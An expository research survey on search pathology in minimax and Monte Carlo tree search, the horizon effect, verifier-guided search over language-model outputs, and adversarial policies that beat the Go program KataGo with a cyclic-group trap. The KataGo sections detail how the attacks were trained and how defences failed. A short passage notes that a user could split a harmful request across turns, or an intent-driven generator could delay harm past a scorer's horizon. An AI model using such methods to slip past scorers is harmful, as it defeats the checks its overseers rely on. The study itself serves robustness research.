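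Pearl suspected another reason why chess is protected: many lines of play end early, which gives the search some exact values. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this by adding a check to the evaluation function for a few boards in Pearl's game that are certain wins, such as one with a complete row of 1s. He played 100 random games for each board size and search depth. The improved function did not get worse with depth in any of the cases where the plain count did.

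In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) offer a rival explanation that relies on neither early endings nor similarity. They argue that Beal's unrealistic assumption is that the evaluation function confuses wins with losses equally often at every depth. They gave each position a value on a continuous scale and added random noise of the same size at every depth. A move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions near an evenly balanced start are nearly balanced too, while many positions deeper in the tree are clearly won or lost. With noise of standard deviation 1, a position worth 0.5 looks lost 31 per cent of the time, but one worth 3 looks lost about once in 700 times. Deeper searches therefore mistake wins for losses less often, and in this model the improvement is large enough to prevent pathology.

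The explanations are compatible. Pearl's game shows that more accurate evaluation at depth is not enough alone. Whether deeper search helps depends on how quickly errors become rarer compared with how quickly minimax multiplies them. Similar neighbouring positions slow the multiplication, and clear-cut positions reduce the errors that enter at the bottom of the search tree. Chess probably benefits from both. Luštrek's 2004 paper examined 450,000 positions searched by the chess program Crafty and found that a single move usually changed the evaluation very little, as either explanation requires.

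### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the results below a move instead of alternating strictly between largest and smallest, so it was unclear whether the old findings applied to it. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that it can be pathological too. They studied UCT, the most widely used version, which has no neural network to propose moves. It adds to each move's average result a bonus of

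$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where n and n_j count visits as in the earlier formula, and a larger c makes the search spread its visits more evenly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games from the top down, labelling every position as a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a rate of 0, every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one does. To get realistic evaluations, they collected about 100,000 chess positions by each of two sampling methods and used a deep search by the chess engine Stockfish to decide which side was winning. They then recorded the scores Stockfish gave the same positions without any search. Each winning position in the artificial games received a random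 score from those recorded for winning chess positions, and each losing position received one from those recorded for losing positions.

The games could last up to 50 moves. For each combination of critical rate, branching factor, scoring method and c, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. They divided the share of correct choices at each budget by the share at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 meant that extra search had made correct choices less frequent. At a critical rate of 1, they found this pathology whatever the other settings. At 0.9 it appeared mainly when the branching factor and c were both large, and at 0.5 it almost vanished.

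They also proved that, at a critical rate of 1, a large enough c causes pathology even if the program knows the true value of every position it visits. With two moves per position, we can see why by counting the positions won for the player choosing, first below the winning move and then below the losing one.

| Further moves ahead | Below the winning move | Below the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
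| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

Both shares approach one third. A search that spreads its visits evenly mostly visits these distant positions, so their averages no longer distinguish the two moves. The proof only works with an extreme value of c, about 330 for a budget of 100 iterations when scores run from 0 to 1. Much smaller values were enough in the experiments.

The result is consistent with the rival explanation, though Nguyen and Ramanujan do not present it that way. Stockfish scores positions on a fine scale, and this did not prevent pathology. But the artificial games use the same recorded scores at every depth, so deeper evaluations are never more reliable than shallow ones, which is the condition Lustrek and colleagues blame. It is also uncertain how common such games are. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten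 of the alternatives to the best move gave up the win. They found hardly any pathology when they ran UCT on fairly small versions of Pearl's game that fit in memory, and they leave open whether it occurs in real applications.

### How far the parallel with best-of-N holds

None of these studies tested selection among language model outputs, so the comparison is an inference from how the procedures work. Game search and best-of-N both rely on a fixed, imperfect estimate, and in both a larger budget can produce a worse choice. Wilson and colleagues describe an experiment on the endgame of king and rook against king in which deeper search made the values less accurate but could still improve the choice of move. This was because the evaluation function was off by a similar amount everywhere, so the moves kept their order. Similarly, a scorer that rates every answer two points too high doesn't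 change which answer best-of-N picks.

The mechanism behind Beal's result does not carry over to best-of-N, because it depends on errors passing through many levels, and drawing more samples only widens a single level. Suppose a scorer passes or fails each output and is wrong about a random 10 per cent of them. If 30 per cent of the generator's outputs are good, then 27 per cent of all outputs are good and pass, and 7 per cent are bad and pass. If any of the N samples pass, best-of-N returns one of the passing outputs at random, which has a 27 in 34 chance of being good. The chance of a good output rises from 30 per cent at N = 1 to 47 per cent at N = 2 and 78 per cent at N = 10, and then levels off at 79 per cent. Random errors that would ruin a deep minimax search therefore only limit the gain from drawing more samples.

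Minimax also has a minimizing step, which best-of-N lacks, and this step offsets the overestimation caused by taking a maximum. Suppose four outputs are equally good, and the scorer's error on each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Best-of-N picks the highest score, which is 1.03 too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, because overestimates decide the outcome. If the same four scores form a game tree, with two moves and two replies to each, minimax takes the lower score of each pair and then the higher of those two. The result is only 0.10 too low on average.

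This difference affects how bad the result can get. In all of Nau's exact calculations, the chance of a correct choice stays above one half, because deeper search loses information about which move is better but gains none that favours the worse move. The program loses the benefit of searching. The opponent in Pearl's game does not aim at the evaluation function's mistakes either, unlike the players who have learned to beat Go programs. Selecting exploits can do worse than chance, so the user may be worse off than if the designer had never searched. In the earlier example of a scorer that is wrong about its top 2 per cent, a single random answer beats best-of-N from N = 34 onwards.

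Of the three factors in pathology, only local similarity has a close counterpart in scorer errors, and this too is an inference. In games, local similarity is how far neighbouring positions share their values. The counterpart is how far the candidates for one prompt share their scoring errors. In the earlier bell-curve model, where quality and error have the same spread, the top-scoring output of 100 is 1.77 better than average. If half of the error's variance is common to all the candidates, that half cannot affect their order, and the figure rises to 2.05. Sharing helps only if it extends to all candidates. A scorer that overrates every answer with a made-up citation also makes related errors, but these lift a whole group of bad answers to the top.

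The branching factor of a game tree has no counterpart in best-of-N, although N resembles the number of moves in a position. A high branching factor does harm by multiplying errors over many levels, and best-of-N has only one level. Scorers, like evaluation functions, can be coarse or fine, but the effect is different. The coarse pass-or-fail scorer produced ties among outputs that were mostly good, so more samples did no harm. A few exploits can outrank a large number of good outputs only if the scorer has a finer scale.

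Tree search over text is closer to the game studies because it has many levels. Pathology can occur without an opponent. Zuckerman and colleagues cite work that found it in 19.7 per cent of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one person, and to some degree in more than 90 per cent of a set of path-finding problems. Luštrek traced the path-finding cases to peculiarities of the algorithm, such as planning a new route only every few steps, so they are weak evidence about text. The averaging problem in UCT is a more plausible risk for long solutions in which one wrong step is fatal. Even there, a correct step leaves at least one correct solution below it, while a fatal step leaves none. With exact scores, the two branches would therefore never become identical, whereas they nearly do in a game where the opponent can also blunder. With noisy scores, the difference could still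 be too small to detect.

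## The horizon effect and the scoring of unfinished answers

A game program has to stop searching somewhere, and it can choose a bad move because the decisive event lies just past that point. Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). In the programs he studied, a loss that the evaluation function could not detect at the end of the search did not affect the choice of move. Searching far enough along the right line removes the horizon effect, whereas in search pathology errors multiply on the way back up the tree, and each extra level can add to them.

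### A bishop that White cannot save

The classic example comes from Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives it in modern notation. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop has no safe retreat, because if it goes to b3, Black traps it by advancing another pawn to c4. The program searches three half-moves ahead: its own move, the reply, and its next move. It then plays out any captures and adds up the pieces.

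| Line | Position when the search stops | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.Bb3 c4 2.any move | Black can capture the bishop | Bishop lost |
| 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6 | Black has taken the bishop, White a knight | About even |
| 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 | No capture wins the bishop | Pawn lost |

The program plays 1.e5 because losing a pawn looks better than losing a bishop. In the last line, Black still wins the bishop by advancing the pawn to c4, but the program never examines that move because it would be the fourth half-move and is not a capture.

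After 1...dxe5 the threat is again within the program's search depth. The program chooses 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and again ends just before the pawn advances. By Shannon's values White has now given up three points, as much as the bishop is worth, and will lose the bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

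Berliner called this the negative horizon effect. In the positive version, the program takes a gain too early because a better form of it lies beyond its search depth. In one of his endgames, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. The program, searching three half-moves ahead, pushes the pawn at once, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. White must then mate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. White could have secured the queen with two quiet bishop moves that Black had no way to prevent.

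### Quiescence search

Counting pieces in the middle of an exchange gives misleading results. If White's queen has just taken a protected rook, White appears to be a rook ahead, although Black will take the queen on the next move. Programs therefore add a quiescence search. At the depth limit, the program checks whether the position is quiet, meaning that no move would change its value sharply. If it is not quiet, the program searches only forcing moves, usually captures, until none remain, and then evaluates the position.

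Searching the extra positions takes time, and in a game as volatile as Go it can use up much of the total search time. To save time, the program has to leave out most moves, which creates a new horizon. The program in the bishop example failed even with a quiescence search, because that search covered captures but not moves that attack a trapped piece. The chess programmer Greenblatt reduced the problem by searching a newly preferred line two half-moves further, which is enough to expose the pawn's advance. This would still miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that moving the horizon was not enough. In a 1992 passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

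Berliner addressed the horizon effect by using the same rules throughout the search, with no separate phase for captures. His program CAPS-II considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position, so it regularly looked ten half-moves ahead, while the best programs of the day managed five. It solved some deep problems but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

An opponent who knows about the horizon effect can exploit it. Friedel described a way to draw a lost endgame against a popular chess computer of 1983. The computer had a knight trapped in the corner, and if the human took it, the computer would win with its pawns. The human instead left the knight there, with its capture just within the computer's search depth. The computer gave away two pawns to postpone the capture, and the game became a draw.

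### Where scorers of language models stop

A scorer has a horizon when it rates something before the decisive part has happened. The parallel with chess is an inference, but several common scoring setups fit it.

| What the scorer rates | What comes afterwards | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| An unfinished answer | The rest of the answer | The generator |
| One reply in a conversation | Later messages and replies | The user and the generator |
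| An action by an AI agent | Its consequences | The agent's later actions and the outside world |

A horizon can do harm even without an adversary. Suppose a beam search over a mathematical solution uses a scorer that checks whether each step is correct. Restating the problem or introducing notation is safe, but the step that would solve the problem might be wrong. The search could then favour solutions that put off the difficult step, though this too is an inference. The chess program put off the loss of its bishop in much the same way.

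An adversary can place harm after the scored part in all three arrangements. This is hardest when the system scores unfinished answers, provided a scorer also rates the complete answer before anyone reads it. That protection disappears if the system displays the text as the generator writes it.

A conversation has no natural end at which to score the whole. A user can spread a harmful request over several turns so that each reply looks harmless on its own. A scorer that reads the entire conversation can detect this only after enough turns have taken place.

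A generator that acts with intent could choose an action whose harm comes later. The designer can let the action run its course before scoring it only if a simulation is available or the action is reversible. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) trains agents using scores assigned before the outcome is known, so the scorer has little information. It receives the task, the agent's recent actions, what those actions returned and any rewards so far. For long tasks with software tools, the system adds simple signals such as repeated actions, error messages, and whether the agent looked at evidence before editing.

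### Verifier-guided search against repeated sampling

The most direct evidence on scoring unfinished answers comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter generators on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and on MATH, a harder set with five levels of difficulty. They guided a beam search with either an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, or a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. The search generated eight continuations of each partial solution it kept.

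Yu and colleagues compared the finished solutions from this search with an equal number of independent samples. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution, here called the hit rate. With one finished solution, search guided by the process reward model beat repeated sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The search fell behind even though it generated roughly eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions.

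The next table gives the hit rate of search minus the hit rate of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the generators. "Unfamiliar" means Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
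| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficit at 32 solutions grows with difficulty, even though guided search is supposed to help most on hard problems. On unfamiliar problems, the deficit is clearly larger for the outcome model but only one to two points larger for the process model. The generator had not trained on those difficulty levels either, so the comparison does not isolate the scorer's effect. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training labels weakened the process model.

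As the search followed more paths in parallel, its hit rate kept rising, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. When Yu and colleagues instead held the number of paths at eight and generated more candidates to choose from, using the same scorer, the hit rate stopped improving and in some cases fell.

Their explanation is that the scorer discards every path that could still have succeeded. To test this, they completed each partial solution several times (4 times on GSM8K and 16 on MATH) and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the problems that search with the outcome model had failed to solve, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and kept none of them. In the rest, the generator had produced no valid partial solutions. Discarding was most common where valid partial solutions were rare.

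These percentages probably overstate the scorer's mistakes, because a partial solution that succeeds once in 16 attempts counts as valid even though dropping it may be reasonable. The hit rate also favours repeated sampling, because independent samples fail separately, while solutions from a beam search share their early steps and tend to fail together. Repeated sampling also needs no scorer here, since any correct sample counts, but a user who receives a single answer depends on a scorer with either method.

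### Later tests of the answer returned

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the chosen answers on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using one generator and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8, which chose the answer whose last step scored highest, averaged 72.7 per cent. The better of two beam searches averaged 71.9 per cent and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2. These gaps could be due to chance, but both search methods generated considerably more text than best-of-8. Always continuing from the single best-rated step was significantly less accurate than best-of-8, and raising the number of options per step from 6 to 20 didn't help.

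At least one of eight samples was correct on 79.8 per cent of problems, so the scorer often ranked a wrong answer above a right one. The correlation between score and final correctness was also weaker earlier in a solution, falling from about 0.5 near the end to 0.37 ten steps before it. Some of this drop would occur even with a perfect scorer, because a solution with ten steps left can still end in a right or wrong answer.

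*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) compared beam search with best-of-N for two small generators on four problem sets, using the same process reward model for both methods. Beam search caught up with best-of-N as the budget grew. With a budget of 16, it won one of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost six. With a budget of 64, it won four, tied one and lost three. Its accuracy rose with the budget in all eight cases, for example from 72.4 to 76.6 per cent on MATH problems with one generator. Two of the problem sets had only 30 questions, so some of these wins and losses mean little. Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend, and one likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N also had to rely on the scorer in Joo and Klabjan's comparison.

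The effect of widening the search also depends on the scorer. Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under the generator's own probabilities, and the other was a trained process reward model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from no selection to a beam of four with four continuations each.

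| Generator | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | about 0 | +3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates,

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where Δ is the quality gap between right and wrong candidates and σ is the spread of the scorer's errors. A gap of 2.33 times the spread gives 16 candidates, the number that a beam of four produces. The formula assumes a single right candidate however many there are, which they chose as the hardest case. If the share of right candidates stays fixed instead, random errors of equal spread never make a larger pool worse in a single round of selection. The losses under perplexity therefore suggest that it systematically favoured some wrong steps.

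Better-trained scorers can make use of more candidates. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a new step scorer's lead over older ones grew as beam search went from 4 samples to 100. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a similar pattern, with the larger version of its scorer beating an outcome value model by 4.9 per cent on both test sets when given 12 continuations per partial solution. Both papers compare scorers with one another, so they do not show whether guided search beats repeated sampling at the same budget.

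### How a good start gets lost

A chess program searches again after every move, so it eventually finds the threat to its bishop, though too late to recover the pawn. Ordinary beam search never returns to a path it has dropped, so if it drops the right one, looking further ahead afterwards cannot help.

Joo and Klabjan show how this risk builds up. A search that keeps one partial solution must choose a viable one at every step, so the probabilities of surviving each step multiply. With a 2 per cent chance of a fatal choice at each step, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is 45 per cent. A search that keeps w partial solutions fails in this way only if at least w hopeless candidates outscore every viable one, so a fatal step is less likely. As with best-of-N, generating more candidates per step makes both a viable candidate and an overrated one more likely. The proof assumes that the scorer's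 errors never grow as the solution gets longer.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which every score is exact, meaning a correct weighted average over the possible continuations, but beam search still drops the right first choice by the halfway point unless the beam is extremely wide. For an answer of 40 choices, a width of 500,000 would not be enough. An average can mislead because a start with one excellent continuation and many poor ones may score below a start whose continuations are all mediocre. The paper studies backtracking, which lets the search undo earlier choices.

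*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Its beam search ranks unfinished answers by the probability the generator assigns them and uses an outside reward model only on complete ones. The paper proves that the main part of the computation needed for search grows moderately with the length of the answer, whereas existing guarantees for best-of-N can worsen exponentially. In the paper's experiments, beam search also held up better on hard and long problems.

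The proof, however, assumes that the right answer's opening is more probable than every other opening of the same length, by a fixed margin per token. Under that condition, a generator that always took its most probable token would already produce the right answer. He and colleagues show that without this condition, a beam of width one can lose the right answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover right answers whose openings look worse than their rivals, which are the answers the horizon effect puts at risk.

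### Scoring a finished continuation

The closest equivalent to quiescence search for text is to let the generator complete a partial answer and then score the result. Yu and colleagues tried this by generating one completion per candidate and rating it with the same scorer. They also tried choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that the search relied less on the ranking. The table shows the percentage-point improvement in how often a round of selection kept at least one valid partial solution.

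| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Unfamiliar level 4 | Unfamiliar level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the completed answer only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Equal mix of completed and partial scores | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Random choice, weakly weighted by score | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |

Scoring completed answers guided the search better than scoring partial ones, but on the harder problems, relying less on the scorer helped more. Yu and colleagues tested single rounds of selection, so the effect on final results is unknown. A single completion is also a noisy test, because a partial solution that the generator would finish correctly three times in ten fails the test seven times in ten. More completions would reduce the noise but require generating much more text. Even one completion per candidate at each step of a 20-step solution multiplies the amount of generated text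 by about ten.

Cinquin and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo tree search that uses only scores of finished answers. It had the best average rank among their tree searches, although its lead over beam search could be chance, and it did not beat best-of-8. Results for agents are similarly close. *TSR* (2026) compared ways of selecting an agent's attempts during training on FrozenLake, a game of crossing ice without falling into holes. Using only the game's own reward, best-of-N reached 51.0 per cent, beam search 53.4 and a search that looked ahead 52.7. The last two figures have margins of about 1.5 points, so looking ahead showed no advantage over beam search.

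Quiescence search extends the search only at unstable positions, and some recent methods are similarly selective. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, rate the same step repeatedly with random parts of the scorer switched off. In one example, a wrong step scored 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, but the wrong step's ratings varied far more. Their search re-evaluates promising candidates with unstable scores, and it was more accurate than the other search methods they tested. Repeated rating helps when the scorer is unfamiliar with a kind of reasoning, but it gives no information about what comes next. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the scorer's errors average out, and they would not if the scorer consistently overrated an exploit. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) is closer to quiescence search. Its scorer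 estimates how reliable each rating is, and the system uses these estimates to decide which uncertain partial answer to continue.

Another approach is to give the scorer more time. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained scorers that write out their reasoning about each step before rating it. In guided search on 100 MATH problems, their small version did better than a conventional scorer built on the same model but trained on about 90 times as many step labels. Better ratings make fatal choices rarer, but the search still can't reverse them.

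Discarding an unfinished answer is safe only if no continuation could fix it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calls a check sound if it rejects only answers that meet this condition. For example, a program can safely reject a half-written exam timetable that puts two exams in one room at the same hour, provided later entries cannot change earlier ones. Learned scorers generally do not guarantee that the unfinished answers they reject could not have been fixed.

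## Players who exploit a game program's evaluation

The horizon effect leaves chess programs vulnerable to slow plans whose benefits come late. In the 1990s, when the best programs were strong but still beatable, human players developed anti-computer tactics to exploit this weakness. They avoided short traps, which a search of every move nearly always finds, and built up small advantages that would only matter beyond the program's horizon. They also avoided exchanging pieces, because a crowded board offers more moves per position, which makes the search shallower. The results were mixed, and Garry Kasparov lost his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, in which he chose unusual openings to take the program out of its library of stored moves.

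Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search have roughly the opposite weakness. They tend to plan well over the long term but can miss a narrow trap, because they score a move by averaging over many continuations, and a single strong reply may barely change the average. A player who knows exactly how either kind of program will respond can rehearse a winning line and repeat it. Human players had to find such lines by hand, but a learning program can look for them by playing a vast number of games against a copy of its opponent.

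### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, a Go program. KataGo ordinarily trains by playing against itself, so its opponent improves along with it. The adversary instead played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

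The adversary chooses moves by tree search. An ordinary search uses the program's own network to predict both players' moves, but the adversary's search draws the victim's moves from the victim's policy head. It can therefore plan around what KataGo is likely to do, even where a good player would play differently. It doesn't simulate the victim's own search, because doing so at every victim turn would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits.

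The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first trained against an early, weak version. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest version playing without search, KataGo was allowed more and more search, eventually 131,072 visits per move. Training took about 2,200 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 14 per cent of the estimated computing used to train KataGo.

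An earlier adversary, trained with much less compute, used a simpler trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. This adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on the official score, and then passed as well. KataGo lost 247 of a sample of 250 games this way, even though its estimated chance of winning after its last move was always above 99.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training, which produced a second adversary that exploited a different weakness.

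### The cyclic group

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary first builds a small group that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, turning a large deficit into a win. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but still predicts a win many moves after the loss has become irreversible.

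In one game, KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, put its chance of winning above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started its inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In most of the games the adversary wins, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

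The mistake comes from the evaluation. Wang and colleagues made pairs of boards that differed by only a stone or two, with the ring closed on one and broken on the other. The best moves and the safety of every group were the same on both boards, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that form a ring. These groups are very rare in normal games, so self-play gives the network few examples to learn from.

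The adversary itself plays badly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level, and a novice on the research team beat it. Its strategy works only if the opponent ignores the encirclement, as KataGo does and people generally do not. A Go rating summarizes results against ordinary opponents, so a highly rated program can still lose to a weak player that causes one particular mistake.

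The weakness extends beyond one copy of KataGo. The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that normally beat the best humans. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

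### How the results change with search

The table shows how often the cyclic adversary beat KataGo as KataGo's search budget varied, with the early-passing restriction switched off. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

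More search made KataGo harder to beat. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between them could be due to chance, but both win rates are clearly below 97.3 per cent. The last figure may also understate the benefit of search, because Wang and colleagues ran the ten-million-visit searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in reasonable time. Using that many threads tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games at a budget that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

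Win rates alone do not show that search improved KataGo's judgement. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more. To separate these effects, a Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo then searched those positions again with more visits.

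| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

Search therefore corrected many of the mistakes. But these games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final version set longer traps. The capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape in 25 of the earlier version's wins, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 of the final version's wins against ten million visits. Part of the increase may be because a victim that searches this much escapes the shorter traps and loses only to the longer ones.

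Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. Each position was again its last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five. KataGo can therefore still make the error with a thousand times more search, but the test does not give a win rate at a billion visits because all five positions came from lost games.

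The adversary gained little from its own search. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600, and more than 600 did not help and may have lowered its win rate. Predicting the victim more accurately helped more. In 50 games against a million-visit victim, the adversary lost nine, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. When its search also simulated the victim's search, it found the right move in all five positions. Some positions needed only 10 or 100 simulated visits, while one needed 100,000.

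### Three defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. In the second defence, they trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, a new victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against that victim.

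The third defence was a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

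All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives each adversary's total training compute, including that of the older adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
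| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Further positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Further positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
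| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, while adapting the original adversary to beat it took about 410. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, reaching the level of top human players only with about 32,000 visits, so it is an imperfect test of the network type. Still, its losses show that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the most likely shared cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions.

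Defending against a known attack took little compute. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91 per cent to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's fell from 65 per cent to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. But training an older adversary for about 290 more GPU-days then produced the cyclic attack that beat the May 2024 network. The nine rounds used 282 GPU-days to train the victims and 5,114 to train the adversaries. Each victim learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but the final victim still lost to the ninth adversary, which had trained against it. The final victim was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of games to the original network when both used 4,096 visits.

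People see nearly all of these attacks as variations on one idea, and someone who knows how to stop one almost certainly knows how to stop the rest, but the networks learned each variation separately. The gift attack is not one of these variations. It induces KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from taking one back.

The attacks also differ in how well they withstand more search by the victim. The gift attack and the separately trained attack on the nine-round victim became less effective as the victim's visits rose, while the strongest cyclic attacks weakened much less. Tseng and colleagues found that a victim needs a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget, even though these adversaries are far weaker players than the copy.

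### KataGo in 2026

Later networks have probably reduced the weakness, but no good evidence shows that they have removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and loses significantly less often to the existing cyclic adversary. But beating an existing adversary is an easier test than beating a new one. Tseng and colleagues describe this design as more robust but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

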